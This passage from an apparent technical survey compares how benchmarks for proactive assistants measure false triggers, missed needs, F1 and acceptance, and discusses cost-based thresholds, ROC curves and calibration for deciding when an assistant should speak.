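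The figures also depend on the version of the paper, so anyone comparing a new model with them needs to know which version they are using. On the 64 delivery and smart-home items, o1's FTR was 3.57% in an earlier version and is 13.33% in the May 2026 revision. In the same revision, the commands-only model has an SR of 9.18% and an FTR of 93.16%, while the model that reasons and writes a recommendation first has an SR of 8.02% and an FTR of 2.06%.

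### What to state beside the two numbers

Most of this detective work would be unnecessary if papers printed a few more counts. Anyone who publishes an SR and an FTR should state:

- how many moments call for help, how many call for silence, and how many accept either
- whether a correct silence counts as a success, and what an always-silent assistant scores under the same rule
- the share of needs met, computed over the moments of need alone, which no amount of silence can raise
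- how many outputs were unreadable for each model, and how each rate treats them
- the raw counts behind both rates, so that a reader can see whether every model has the same denominator
- what a match requires (function names only, or parameters as well), who or what judges it, and how often the judge agrees with people on silences and on actions separately
- which version of the test data the results use, and whether the rival models' figures come from a fresh run or from an earlier paper

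## Reading other measures that go by similar names

Few papers on proactive assistants report a false trigger rate (FTR) under that name. More report "false alarms" or "false detections", which can refer to different quantities. Chen and Wang's false-alarm rate for memory assistants is an FTR, because they calculate it only over cases where silence is right. In ProactiveBench, Lu and colleagues use "False-Alarm" for the share of the assistant's suggestions that the user didn't want. This is the rejected-suggestion share, which equals one minus precision.

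Both figures matter to a user. FTR measures how often the phone interrupts someone who wants to be left alone. The rejected-suggestion share measures what fraction of the messages the phone sends weren't worth reading. An assistant can do well on one and badly on the other.

False-trigger rate (FTR) and the False-Alarm figure in ProactiveBench are easy to confuse, but they have different denominators and can't be compared directly. Ding and colleagues cite ProactiveBench as evidence that even strong models struggle to keep "false-trigger rates" low, although its False-Alarm column doesn't measure that rate. A reader might then compare the 7.21% FTR of Ding and colleagues' system with the 51.85% that ProactiveBench reports for GPT-4o and conclude, without basis, that the newer system is seven times better at staying silent.

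### Converting one into the other

The conversion depends on the base rate of need, *b*. Let *h* be the share of needs that the assistant meets with a right action, *w* the share at which it takes a wrong action, and *R* the rejected-suggestion share. As a share of all moments, right actions are *b* × *h*, wrong actions are *b* × *w*, and false triggers are (1 − *b*) × FTR. Wrong actions and false triggers are both unwanted, so

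*R* = [*b* × *w* + (1 − *b*) × FTR] ÷ [*b* × *h* + *b* × *w* + (1 − *b*) × FTR]

To go the other way, note that *R* ÷ (1 − *R*) is the number of unwanted suggestions for each wanted one. Multiplying it by *b* × *h* gives all the unwanted suggestions. Subtracting the wrong actions leaves the false triggers, and dividing by 1 − *b* turns them into a rate:

FTR = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [*h* × *R* ÷ (1 − *R*) − *w*]

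Suppose a user needs help at 200 of 1,000 moments. The assistant takes the right action at 140 of them (70%), takes a wrong action at 20 (10%) and misses the rest. If half of all its suggestions are unwanted, the unwanted ones must also number 140. Twenty of these are the wrong actions, so the other 120 are false triggers. Dividing 120 by the 800 moments that needed no action gives an FTR of 15%.

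With the same *R*, *h* and *w*, the FTR would be 60% if the user needed help at half of all moments, and about 3% if they needed it at one moment in twenty. A rejected-suggestion share of 50% could therefore come from an assistant that often interrupts when the user doesn't need help or from one that rarely does.

### What ProactiveBench counts

The main ProactiveBench results date from 2024 and cover models that newer ones have since replaced. They are still worth reading closely because later papers that use the benchmark report the same columns.

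Lu and colleagues use their reward model as the judge and, in the appendix, sort its verdicts into accepted suggestions, rejected suggestions, correct silences and missed needs. The rejected group includes suggestions made when the user wanted no help and suggestions made when the user wanted a different kind of help. The False-Alarm column therefore mixes false triggers with wrong actions.

The paper describes recall in two ways. The main text includes correct silences among the successes, which would be very unusual. The appendix gives a different formula:

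recall = accepted suggestions ÷ (accepted suggestions + missed needs)

The published results match the appendix formula, which leaves out correct silences. Claude 3 Sonnet's percentages fit 25 accepted suggestions, 42 rejected ones, 66 missed needs and 94 correct silences. With these counts, the formula gives 25 ÷ (25 + 66), or 27.47%, which is the published figure. Adding correct silences to both the numerator and the denominator would have given about 64%.

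Even the appendix formula is lenient, because a wrong action at a moment of need doesn't count against recall. The hypothetical assistant from earlier took 300 right actions and 100 wrong ones, and missed 100 needs. Its recall is 60% in the usual sense but 300 ÷ 400, or 75%, under this formula. An assistant that made a suggestion at every event would have a recall of 100% under this formula even if only one suggestion were accepted.

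The paper gives only percentages for its models, but the counts below yield the same percentages. Qwen2-7B is a small open model that Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on their own data.

| Model | Accepted | Rejected | Missed needs | Correct silences | Accuracy | F1 | "False-Alarm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 25 | 42 | 66 | 94 | 52.42% | 31.65% | 62.69% |
| GPT-4o | 104 | 112 | 2 | 9 | 49.78% | 64.60% | 51.85% |
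| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 111 | 112 | 0 | 4 | 50.66% | 66.47% | 50.22% |
| GPT-4o, up to three suggestions at once | 143 | 82 | 0 | 8 | 64.81% | 77.72% | 36.44% |

The first three rows add up to 227 events and the last to 233. The test set has 233 events according to the paper, but 227 according to the notes published with the project's code, *ProactiveBench*. The published results seem to mix two versions of the test. Six events are too few to affect any large difference, but they could affect a close ranking.

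### F1 and the assistant that always speaks

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With the ProactiveBench groups, F1 is twice the accepted suggestions divided by the sum of twice the accepted suggestions, the rejected suggestions and the missed needs. Correct silences aren't in the formula, so adding more of them doesn't change the score. An assistant can still raise its F1 by replacing a bad suggestion with silence, because that reduces the number of rejected suggestions.

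The best model in the main results was the fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, with a recall of 100%, a precision of 49.78% and an F1 of 66.47%. It made a suggestion at 223 of 227 events. An assistant that made a suggestion at all 227, without judging whether help was needed, would get the same three scores if 113 of its suggestions, just under half, happened to be accepted.

An assistant that makes a suggestion at every event, and has a share *p* of its suggestions accepted, has an F1 of 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*). If the content of its suggestions were perfect, it would score 66.7% on a test where users needed help at half of all events, and 9.5% on a test where they needed help at one event in twenty. An F1 of 66% is therefore worthless as evidence of good timing on the first test, though it could be excellent on the second. Any paper that reports F1 should also report the score an always-act assistant would get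 on the same test.

F1 also implies a trade-off between unwanted interruptions and accepted suggestions. Suppose three more events are added to the fine-tuned Qwen2-7B's results, and the user would accept a suggestion at only one of them. If the model stays silent at all three, it adds one missed need, and its F1 falls to 66.3%. If it speaks at all three, it adds one accepted suggestion and two rejected ones, and its F1 is again 66.3%. At this level, then, one accepted suggestion offsets two unwanted interruptions, a ratio that some users might agree with but that was set without asking them.

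Fine-tuning improved the Qwen model's suggestions more than its ability to stay silent. Before training, its False-Alarm figure was 56.00%, and it made a suggestion at 225 of 227 events. Training lowered the figure to 50.22% and 12 more suggestions were accepted, but the model still made a suggestion at 223 events. LLaMA-3.1-8B, the other model that Lu and colleagues trained, improved somewhat at staying silent, with correct silences rising from 4 to 15. Lu and colleagues note that their trained models still tend to offer as much help as possible.

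### Why accuracy and F1 disagree

Claude 3 Sonnet has higher accuracy than GPT-4o (52.42% versus 49.78%) but a much lower F1 score (31.65% versus 64.60%). GPT-4o made a suggestion at 216 of 227 events, while Claude 3 Sonnet made one at only 67.

Accuracy counts accepted suggestions and correct silences equally. Claude 3 Sonnet had 25 accepted suggestions and 94 correct silences, for a total of 119 successes. GPT-4o had 104 accepted suggestions and 9 correct silences, for a total of 113. F1 leaves out correct silences, so it counts only 25 of Claude 3 Sonnet's successes, compared with 104 of GPT-4o's. Claude 3 Sonnet's 66 missed needs lower its F1 score further.

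The models are effectively tied on accuracy, because a difference of six events out of 227 could easily be chance. The difference in F1 is far too large to be chance, but it mostly reflects how F1 is calculated for an assistant that seldom speaks. Neither score shows that one model was simply better. GPT-4o was far more useful to people who wanted help, but it was also far more annoying to those who didn't. Claude 3 Sonnet missed most of the needs it could have met, and the judge rejected 63% of the suggestions it did make.

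The False-Alarm column doesn't reflect that annoyance. GPT-4o has a lower false-alarm rate than Claude 3 Sonnet, at 51.85% against 62.69%, but Claude 3 Sonnet has a much lower FTR. Claude 3 Sonnet was correctly silent at 94 events and had 42 suggestions rejected. Its FTR was therefore 42 ÷ 136, or 31%, if every rejection was a false trigger, and lower if some were wrong actions.

GPT-4o's FTR has to be estimated because the paper doesn't give the number of no-action events. The judge approved of Claude 3 Sonnet's silence at 94 events, so at least 94 events called for silence. GPT-4o was correctly silent at only 9, which leaves at least 85 false triggers, or 90%. If all 112 of its rejected suggestions were false triggers, the rate would be 112 ÷ 121, or 93%. The 90% figure assumes that the judge is consistent across models, which isn't quite true. But even if only 50 of the 94 silences were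 right, GPT-4o would have spoken at at least 41 of those 50 events.

GPT-4o had a lower "false-alarm" figure than Claude 3 Sonnet, but it interrupted about nine times in ten when it should have been silent, while Claude 3 Sonnet did so less than a third of the time. GPT-4o's figure was lower because it had many more accepted suggestions, which made false triggers a smaller share of all its suggestions.

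### Three suggestions at once

Lu and colleagues also let the models offer up to three suggestions at each event. The judge checked each one, and the whole group counted as accepted if any suggestion was acceptable. With this change, GPT-4o's False-Alarm figure fell from 51.85% to 36.44%, which a reader might take as a sign that the assistant was more restrained in making suggestions.

GPT-4o spoke slightly more often when it was allowed three suggestions (225 of 233 events, or 97%) than when it was allowed one (216 of 227, or 95%), and the user had more to read each time. At one extreme, if it offered three suggestions every time it spoke and at most one in each group was acceptable, the user would have received 675 suggestions and rejected 532, or 79%. The paper doesn't give the true number, but counting each suggestion separately could easily have made the figure rise instead of fall.

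The improvement was in the chance that at least one suggestion in the group was useful. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute the drop mainly to better suggestions. A measure of over-triggering shouldn't improve just because the assistant makes more suggestions, though offering a short list may well be good design, since a user can skim three lines almost as quickly as one.

The experiment helps separate wrong actions from false triggers. If each suggestion had an independent 51.85% chance of rejection, all three would fail 14% of the time, but they failed 36% of the time. In many of the events where all three failed, the user probably wanted nothing, so more suggestions would not have helped.

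GPT-4o offered at least one acceptable suggestion at 143 events in the larger test set. If the smaller test set is the larger one with six events removed, at least 137 of its 227 events involved a need. GPT-4o met 104 of these needs with a single suggestion and was silent at 2. The other events, at least 31, were counted among its 112 "false alarms", although the user would have accepted a different suggestion. Recall in the usual sense counts them as missed needs, which lowers GPT-4o's recall from the published 98.11% to at most 76% (104 ÷ 137).

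This leaves at most 90 no-action events. GPT-4o spoke at 81 of them, so its FTR is again about 90%. The conversion formula has to subtract wrong actions because counting all 112 rejections as false triggers would give an impossible rate of 124%.

This slightly contradicts Claude 3 Sonnet's results, which implied at least 94 no-action events. The judge must therefore have approved of silence from one model and a suggestion from another at four or more events. A real user might also be content with either. But the number of no-action events then varies with the model, as with ProactiveMobile, so nobody can calculate an exact FTR.

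### Other denominators

*ContextAgent* (2025) describes an earlier system from the team behind ProAgent, along with a benchmark of 1,000 situations called ContextAgentBench. Each situation has a score from 1 to 5 for how much it calls for help, and the assistant should act at 3 or above. The paper reports accuracy, "missed detection" and "false detection" but gives no formulas. The three add up to 100% in its results, apart from rounding, so each must be a share of the whole test. False detection here is the number of false triggers divided by the number of situations tested, including those where the user needed help.

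Dividing by all moments makes the false detection figure smaller than the FTR. The Qwen2.5-7B version of ContextAgent has a false detection figure of 9.1%. Converting this to an FTR means dividing it by the share of moments that needed no action, which can be estimated from other models' results. One model had false detections at 31.6% of all moments, so at least that many needed no action. Another missed needs at 41.1% of moments, so at most 58.9% needed no action. The FTR behind the 9.1% was therefore between 15% and 29%. Even an assistant that acted at every moment, with an FTR of 100%, would have a false detection figure of at most 58.9% on this test.

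*PROEVENT* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2026) is a benchmark in which an assistant keeps a user's timetable up to date by reading their chat messages. Its "false detection rate" is the share of steps needing no change at which the assistant makes one anyway, so it is an FTR. Its "missed need rate" is the share of steps needing a change at which the assistant does nothing. Neither rate counts a wrong change at a step that did need one, such as writing down two o'clock when friends move lunch from noon to one. *PROEVENT* measures such errors with separate precision and recall figures, which count individual changes to the timetable instead of steps.

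FDR can stand for false detection rate, but statisticians use it for the false discovery rate, which corresponds to the rejected-suggestion share. A reader who goes by the abbreviation alone could easily choose the wrong denominator.

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes PARE, a benchmark in which a language model plays a phone user who moves from screen to screen, and the assistant can propose a task at any turn. For example, if a roommate's message says the soap has run out, the assistant might offer to add soap to a half-finished shopping list. The proposal rate is the share of turns at which the assistant proposes a task, and the acceptance rate is the share of proposals that the simulated user accepts.

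Neither rate depends on whether the user needed help at a given turn, so they can't be used to calculate an FTR. Nathani and colleagues treat a lower proposal rate as better because too many proposals annoy people, but an assistant that never made a proposal would have the best possible rate. The two rates are more informative together, since multiplying the proposal rate by one minus the acceptance rate gives the number of unaccepted proposals per turn, a rough measure of how much the assistant bothers the user.

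Unaccepted proposals include some that the user never rejected. The simulated user can ignore a proposal and read the relevant email first, or the simulation can end before the user decides. The user accepted only 17.6% of proposals from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, but rejected just 6.4% outright. Nathani and colleagues interpret most of the rest as proposals that came too early, which is a timing error but doesn't show that the user disliked the idea.

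The table below applies these measures to the same hypothetical assistant. When the user needs help, it takes the right action 60% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also speaks up at 10% of no-action moments. The last two columns differ only in how often the user wants help, and both assume that the user accepts every right action and nothing else. As need becomes rarer, the false detection figure almost doubles and the ProactiveBench False-Alarm figure more than doubles, while PARE's proposal rate appears to improve. The only measures that stay the same are ProactiveBench's version of recall and the rates calculated separately for moments of need or for no-action moments.

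| Test | Measure | What it counts | Divided by | Help wanted at 500 of 1,000 moments | Help wanted at 50 of 1,000 moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProactiveMobile | False trigger rate | False triggers | No-action moments | 10% | 10% |
| ProactiveBench | False-Alarm | Wrong actions and false triggers | All suggestions | 33% | 78% |
| ProactiveBench | Recall | Accepted suggestions | Accepted suggestions plus missed needs | 75% | 75% |
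| ProactiveBench | Accuracy | Accepted suggestions and correct silences | All events | 75% | 88.5% |
| ProactiveBench | F1 | Twice the accepted suggestions | Twice the accepted suggestions, plus rejected suggestions and missed needs | 71% | 34% |
| ContextAgentBench | False detection | False triggers | All moments | 5% | 9.5% |
| ContextAgentBench | Missed detection | Missed needs | All moments | 10% | 1% |
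| ProEvent | False detection rate | False triggers | Steps that need no change | 10% | 10% |
| ProEvent | Missed need rate | Missed needs | Steps that need a change | 20% | 20% |
| PARE | Proposal rate | All proposals | All turns | 45% | 13.5% |
| PARE | Acceptance rate | Accepted proposals | All proposals | 67% | 22% |

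## Setting the threshold for acting

Many systems decide whether to act by computing a score for how likely the user is to need help, then acting if the score exceeds a trigger threshold. A developer can make the assistant act more or less often by changing the threshold, without retraining the model.

Raising the threshold reduces false triggers but causes the assistant to miss more needs, because no score perfectly separates moments when the user needs help from moments when they don't. If the threshold is low enough that the assistant offers to cool the flat for someone driving home for the evening, it will probably make the same offer to someone going home only to collect a suitcase.

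The table shows a hypothetical assistant at four thresholds. Recall here is the share of moments of need at which the assistant acts, regardless of what it offers.

| Threshold | Recall | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 85% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 65% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 35% | 2% |

Plotting recall against the false trigger rate (FTR) for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from an assistant that never acts, where both rates are zero, to one that always acts, where both are 100%. An assistant that acts at random lies on the straight line between these two points. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen moment of need gets a higher score than a randomly chosen no-action moment, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

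### What each mistake costs

The curve shows which combinations of the two rates are possible. Choosing one requires a view of how bad each mistake is. Let *c* be the cost of a false trigger, *b* the loss from a missed need, and *p* the probability that the user needs help. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, and silence has an expected cost of *p* × *b*. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which rearranges to

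*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

An builds the survey of intervention timing around this rule, written here with an explicit loss for each kind of error. Suppose that coming home to a hot flat is four times as bad as dismissing a pointless offer. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%. At a 30% probability of need, the expected loss is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units from staying silent and 0.7 from acting, so the assistant should make the offer. At 10%, the expected loss is 0.4 from staying silent and 0.9 from acting, so it should stay silent.

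The rule assumes that a well-timed offer is also the right offer. If only a share *r* of well-timed offers are right, and a wrong one interrupts the user and leaves the need unmet, the condition becomes *p* × *r* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*). An assistant that gets the content right 60% of the time should then act only when the probability of need exceeds 33%, instead of 20%.

The value of *c* also varies by action. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compares opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person, which may not be. Two situations with the same risk of error can therefore need different thresholds. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) keeps permission out of the calculation, because otherwise a large enough expected benefit could justify an action the user never authorised.

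Some systems apply the rule to several possible actions at once. The tutoring agent in *DICE* (2026) intervenes only if the log-probability of its most likely intervention exceeds that of silence by a set margin. With a single possible intervention, this is equivalent to the cost rule, and the margin equals the logarithm of *c* ÷ *b*. With several, it is more cautious than the cost rule. If the agent assigns 30% to giving a hint, 30% to correcting the student and 40% to silence, it stays silent at a margin of zero, although its estimates give a 60% chance that some intervention is right.

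The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning users need help at about 30% of the moments that score 30%. Calibration depends on the base rate. The scores of the hypothetical assistant above are calibrated for a test where users need help at half of all moments. If a missed need is four times as bad as a false trigger, 0.2 is the best of the four thresholds on that test, as the rule predicts. Its weighted errors total 350 units per 1,000 moments, compared with 1,310 at 0.8.

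If the same assistant runs on a phone whose owner needs help at one moment in twenty, a threshold of 0.8 gives the lowest loss, 149 units, while 0.2 gives 485. Never acting would give a loss of 200, so the owner would be better off turning the assistant off than using the test's threshold of 0.2. The user's preferences are the same in both cases, but a score of 0.8 in the test corresponds to only about a 17% probability that the owner of this phone needs help.

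### PRPF: keep 90% of the needs

Ding and colleagues chose a threshold for PRPF without assigning a numerical penalty to either kind of mistake. A gate with about 0.1 billion parameters determines whether to run a larger model with 9 billion. When the user's recent behaviour is supplied as screenshots, one part of the gate combines a summary of all of them with the written context to capture habits, and another uses only the last four to capture what the user is doing now. The gate then outputs a score between 0 and 1. If the score is below the threshold, the system stays silent and the larger model doesn't run. Otherwise, the larger model runs and either produces an offer or offers nothing.

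To set the threshold, Ding and colleagues held back a fifth of the 8,876 training items as a development set. They tried every value from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01. Among the values that let the gate pass at least 90% of the moments of need, they chose the one with the fewest false triggers. At the chosen threshold, 0.78, the gate passed 90.42% of the moments of need and 23.08% of the no-action moments in the development set. They then froze the threshold and ran the gate on the test set.

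| | Gate passes the moment on | Gate silences it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User needs help | 2,171 | 239 | 2,410 |
| Silence is right | 169 | 1,081 | 1,250 |

Recall on the test is 2,171 ÷ 2,410, or 90.1%, almost exactly as planned. The gate's false trigger rate is 169 ÷ 1,250, or 13.5%, nearly ten percentage points lower than in development. This gap is probably too large to be due to chance, and may mean that the test's no-action moments are easier to recognise.

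Fixing recall makes sense for the first of two stages because the large model can reject a moment that the gate wrongly passed, but it never receives the 239 needs that the gate blocked. Ding and colleagues list 124 false triggers for the whole system, so the large model stopped at least 45 of the 169 moments that the gate wrongly passed. An assistant with no second check might do better with the opposite rule, which Chen and Wang use for their memory assistants. They fix the false-alarm rate first and then get as many hits as possible, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach.

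The gate's scores aren't calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.78 doesn't mean a 78% chance of a need. This is because Ding and colleagues balanced the two kinds of item in training and used a training loss that gives less weight to easy ones. When they trained the gate five times from different random starting points and applied the same 90% rule each time, the chosen thresholds averaged 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Recall hardly varied (90.16% ± 0.11 points), and FTR averaged 16.2%. The selection rule can therefore be reused across training runs, but the 0.78 threshold is specific to one somewhat lucky run.

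The 90% also describes only the gate. In 34.8% of all screenshot items, the user needs help but PRPF stays silent, which amounts to about 638 missed needs. The gate can have caused at most 85 of these, because 1,235 of the 1,320 items it silenced were text items. The large model must have caused the other 550 or so, and it has no threshold that a developer could lower.

The gate silences so few screenshot items that it can't prevent many false triggers on them. When Ding and colleagues put the same gate in front of GLM-4.6V, a general-purpose model that interrupts very often, the model's FTR fell from 67.04% to 4.15% on text but only from 74.45% to 68.75% on screenshots. A separate threshold for each kind of input would be an obvious thing to try.

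### PRISM: needed, and welcome

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, replace the single score with two: the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept the offer. These can differ. A programmer whose automated tests have just failed may need help, but may wave it away while halfway through a delicate change to a configuration file. Someone else might accept a dinner menu without having needed one. PRISM makes an offer when

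P(accept) ≥ *c* ÷ (*c* + P(need) × *b*)

The derivation follows the cost rule. Acting carries a penalty *c* if the user rejects the offer, and silence carries a penalty *b* if the user needed help and would have accepted it. If *b* is twice *c*, the assistant requires a 33% chance of acceptance when the need is certain, but 67% when the probability of need is only 25%. Oddly, an unneeded offer carries no penalty if the user accepts it.

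When the estimated acceptance falls within 0.1 of the threshold, as it does in about 11% of cases, PRISM runs a slower round of reasoning before deciding. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the slower round lowered the share of rejected suggestions from 28.92% to 21.19% and added 20 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile response time.

Using both probabilities led to a smaller share of unwanted suggestions than using either alone. The share was 62.5% with only the probability of acceptance and 29.1% with only the probability of need. Using both lowered it to 25.2%, and calibrating them lowered it to 22.9%. On an untrained model with uncalibrated probabilities, however, the cost-based thresholds performed worse than a fixed one. A fixed threshold of 0.5 gave an F1 of 80.74%, compared with 70.29% for the formula above. A simpler formula using only the two costs gave 46.83%, because the assistant missed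 more than 60% of the needs.

It is unclear which formula produced the published results. According to an appendix, the threshold is P(need) × *b* ÷ (*c* + P(need) × *b*), and all reported results use this version. This threshold rises with P(need), so the assistant would have to be more certain of acceptance when the user was more likely to need help. In the example above, the 33% and the 67% would swap. The cause seems to be an algebra error that inverted one fraction. But when Fu and colleagues increased the penalty for false alarms, their assistant intervened less often, which fits the formula in the main text and contradicts the one in the appendix.

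Fu and colleagues also propose a single score for the whole trade-off. They vary the penalty for a missed need, which changes how talkative the assistant is, plot the benefit to the user against the burden at each setting, and take the area under the curve. The idea is sound because the score doesn't depend on one threshold and is higher for an assistant that is useful at every level of burden.

Their implementation is harder to trust. The appendix defines burden as the share of events at which the assistant acts, and benefit as the sum of the assistant's own estimated acceptance probabilities at those events, divided by the total number of events. An overconfident assistant would therefore raise its own score. Under these definitions, benefit can never exceed burden, so the area can't exceed 50%. The published figure is 88.52%, so it must involve some unstated rescaling.

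PRISM's main result on ProactiveBench is a "false-alarm" figure of 22.94%, which is the share of suggestions that were rejected. Fu and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model, a version of Qwen3, on examples from the larger DeepSeek-R1, and it outperformed DeepSeek-R1. They publish only percentages, but the following counts reproduce them.

| Model | Accepted | Rejected | Missed needs | Correct silences | "False-Alarm" |
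|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 60 | 3 | 13 | 27.64% |
| Qwen3-8B with PRISM | 178 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22.94% |

PRISM was designed to keep an assistant quiet, but the model it produced spoke at 231 of 233 events and should have spoken at the other two. DeepSeek-R1 was correctly silent 13 times, so the test does include moments that call for no action. The PRISM model interrupted at all of them, giving it a false trigger rate of 100%. It improved on its teacher by making suggestions that the judge rated higher. Human reviewers also rejected fewer of them, 25.91% against 29.70% for the teacher.

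The larger improvement that Fu and colleagues report, from about 50% to 23%, also compares results from two different judges. Their figures for GPT-4o and the older fine-tuned models match those of Lu and colleagues, who used a trained reward model. PRISM was judged by a panel of three language models. The choice of judge may matter a great deal. The panel rejected 26.67% of the suggestions from the original Qwen3-8B, while the reward model rejected 84.93% of Qwen3-8B's suggestions in a later test, though the prompts may have differed too.

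### A small graph-based trigger

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran that later test in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* and concluded that an LLM is not needed for this decision. They represent a computer session as a graph, in which each event links to the files, applications, web pages and searches involved and to the events before and after it. Two edits to the same file therefore connect to the same point in the graph, whereas a language model reading a log has to infer that the two mentions refer to the same file.

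A small neural network passes information along these links and produces two outputs: the probability that the current event warrants help, and a relevance score for each item linked to that event. If the probability is at least 0.5, a language model receives the recent history and up to 20 of the items, and writes a suggestion. The network takes 11 milliseconds per event on a server, while the three language models that Liu and colleagues tried as triggers took between 40 and 3,927 milliseconds.

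Attaching the same network to 14 language models raised F1 on ProactiveBench, as scored by the reward model, for all 14. The average rose by 16.7 points, to 73.96%. Very little of this came from better timing. When the language models received the same items but spoke at every event, they averaged 70.71%, so the trigger added 3.2 points. Replacing the relevant items with random ones lowered F1 by 8.6 points. Removing the network's help but keeping the style instructions (one short sentence that leads with something concrete) lowered F1 by 12.7 points, which suggests that the style instructions alone added about 4. These effects overlap, so they don't add up to the total.

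The trigger also still acts often, at 59% of events with no linked items and 92% of the rest, or about 81% overall. The test's labels mark silence as acceptable at 51% of events, so the trigger must have acted at roughly 60% or more of those.

### More caution or better judgment

A lower FTR can mean that an assistant judges better when to speak or just that it speaks less. Better judgment raises its ROC curve, so it meets more needs at the same FTR. Speaking less only moves it along the existing curve, as happened when Fu and colleagues raised the relative penalty for a false alarm. The rejected share fell from 29.59% to 23.17%, but recall fell from 100% to 89.62% and F1 stayed at about 84%.

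If one system makes fewer errors of both kinds than another, caution alone can't explain the difference. Ding and colleagues' results on ContextAgentBench include an example of this and a counterexample. In these results, false detections and missed needs are shares of all moments, and the share of missed needs is calculated by subtraction from the published accuracy.

| Model | False detections | Missed needs |
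|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 7.2% |
| PRPF | 0.8% | 7.9% |

PRPF makes fewer false detections and misses fewer needs than Qwen3.5-9B. Compared with GPT-5.5, it makes fewer false detections but misses slightly more needs, and a slightly more cautious GPT-5.5 might have matched it. Testing this would require varying GPT-5.5's threshold and measuring how many needs it misses at 0.8% false detections.

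Liu and colleagues provide that kind of evidence for their trigger by reporting AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Their graph network ranks events that require help above the others with an AUC of 0.738, against 0.668 for the best language model they tried. For ranking events where any suggestion is unwelcome below the others, the AUCs are 0.639 and 0.597. The graph network's curve is better, though far from perfect, and the rival triggers were small models with at most 8 billion parameters.

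Calibration, by contrast, can't raise the curve. Liu and colleagues rescaled their trigger's scores to bring them closer to real probabilities. The average calibration error fell from 0.336 to 0.227, but the AUC stayed at 0.703 (on a different set of labels) because rescaling leaves the events in the same order. Rescaling changed no decisions at a threshold of 0.5, but it would have at 0.7, since a score of 0.80 becomes about 0.60. So calibration helps a developer find the right point on the curve, but it doesn't make the assistant better at telling when the user needs help and when it should do nothing.

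When a paper gives no curve, a reader can compare the new system with one that stays silent at random. Liu and colleagues used their trigger to filter the suggestions of Lu and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, without changing the suggestions. The filter removed 21% of the calls to the model, and F1 rose slightly, from 66.47% to 67.38%. Removing 21% of the suggestions at random would have lowered F1 to about 61%, so the trigger was better than chance at selecting which suggestions to remove.

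PRPF's gate did worse in the same comparison with random silence when Ding and colleagues added it to the older ProactiveMobile model. On screenshots, the success rate fell by about a fifth, from 15.61% to 12.61%, while FTR fell only from 23.91% to 21.95%. Staying silent at random often enough to lose a fifth of the successes would also have removed about a fifth of the false triggers, lowering FTR to roughly 19%. The gate's silence may not explain the whole result, because the gate also shortens the list of functions the model can choose from, and the two success rates may not treat silence in the same way.

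The cleanest design keeps the part that writes the suggestions fixed and changes only the part that decides when to speak. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (2026) does this for an assistant that watches video. Training the timing model raised F1 by 11.94 points when the assistant was given exactly what to watch for, but by only 4.73 points when it was given just a general role. Dispider, a rival system in the same tests, made fewer unmatched responses but had an F1 of 1.09%, so a table of false triggers alone might make its timing look better than it was.

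## Comparing models on both rates

A model's rank can change when its output format changes. For *ProactiveMobile*, Kong and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in four ways, varying only what it had to write along with its commands. The table gives each version's success rate (SR) and false trigger rate (FTR) from the May 2026 revision.

| What the model writes | SR | FTR |
|---|---|---|
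| Recommendation, then commands | 20.82% | 13.76% |
| Reasoning, recommendation, commands | 8.02% | 2.06% |
| Commands only | 9.18% | 93.16% |
| Reasoning, commands | 6.36% | 93.06% |

The paper's first version reported an SR of 19.15% and an FTR of 14.77% for the recommendation format. On each rate, the first three formats ranked in the same order as in the later version. The recommendation format ranks first on SR, followed by the commands-only format, while the reasoning version ranks first on FTR and the commands-only version ranks last.

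### When one assistant beats another

One assistant beats another only if it is no worse on both rates and better on at least one. The recommendation format beats the commands-only format because it has a higher SR and a lower FTR. It doesn't beat the version that reasons first, which has a much lower SR but also a much lower FTR. The choice between those two depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

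Based on the published rates, the recommendation format has about 470 more successes and roughly 190 more false triggers than the reasoning version over the 3,660 test items, or about two and a half extra successes for each extra false trigger. Someone who minds a false trigger more than two and a half times as much as they value a success should prefer the reasoning version. Kong and colleagues prefer the recommendation format as the best balance, which is reasonable but depends on how much a false trigger matters relative to a success.

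The 93% figures may be inaccurate because some data appears to be missing. Text items account for about two-thirds of the no-action moments behind the recommendation format's FTR, but the published rates imply only about a fifth for the commands-only format. If the commands-only format's screenshot half is complete, some 900 text moments are missing, probably because the scoring program couldn't read the output. Counting them all as silence would lower the commands-only FTR to about 39%, and counting them all as false triggers would raise it to 97%. The recommendation format does better either way, but the commands-only model's true FTR may be somewhat lower than the published rate.

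### Allowing for chance

A model can lead because the test happened to contain items that suit it. The usual allowance for this is a 95% confidence interval, which for a rate *p* measured on *n* items is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The margin for a difference between two rates is the square root of the sum of the two rates' squared margins. If the difference is smaller than its margin, the test hasn't shown which model is better on that rate, and it is safest to treat them as tied.

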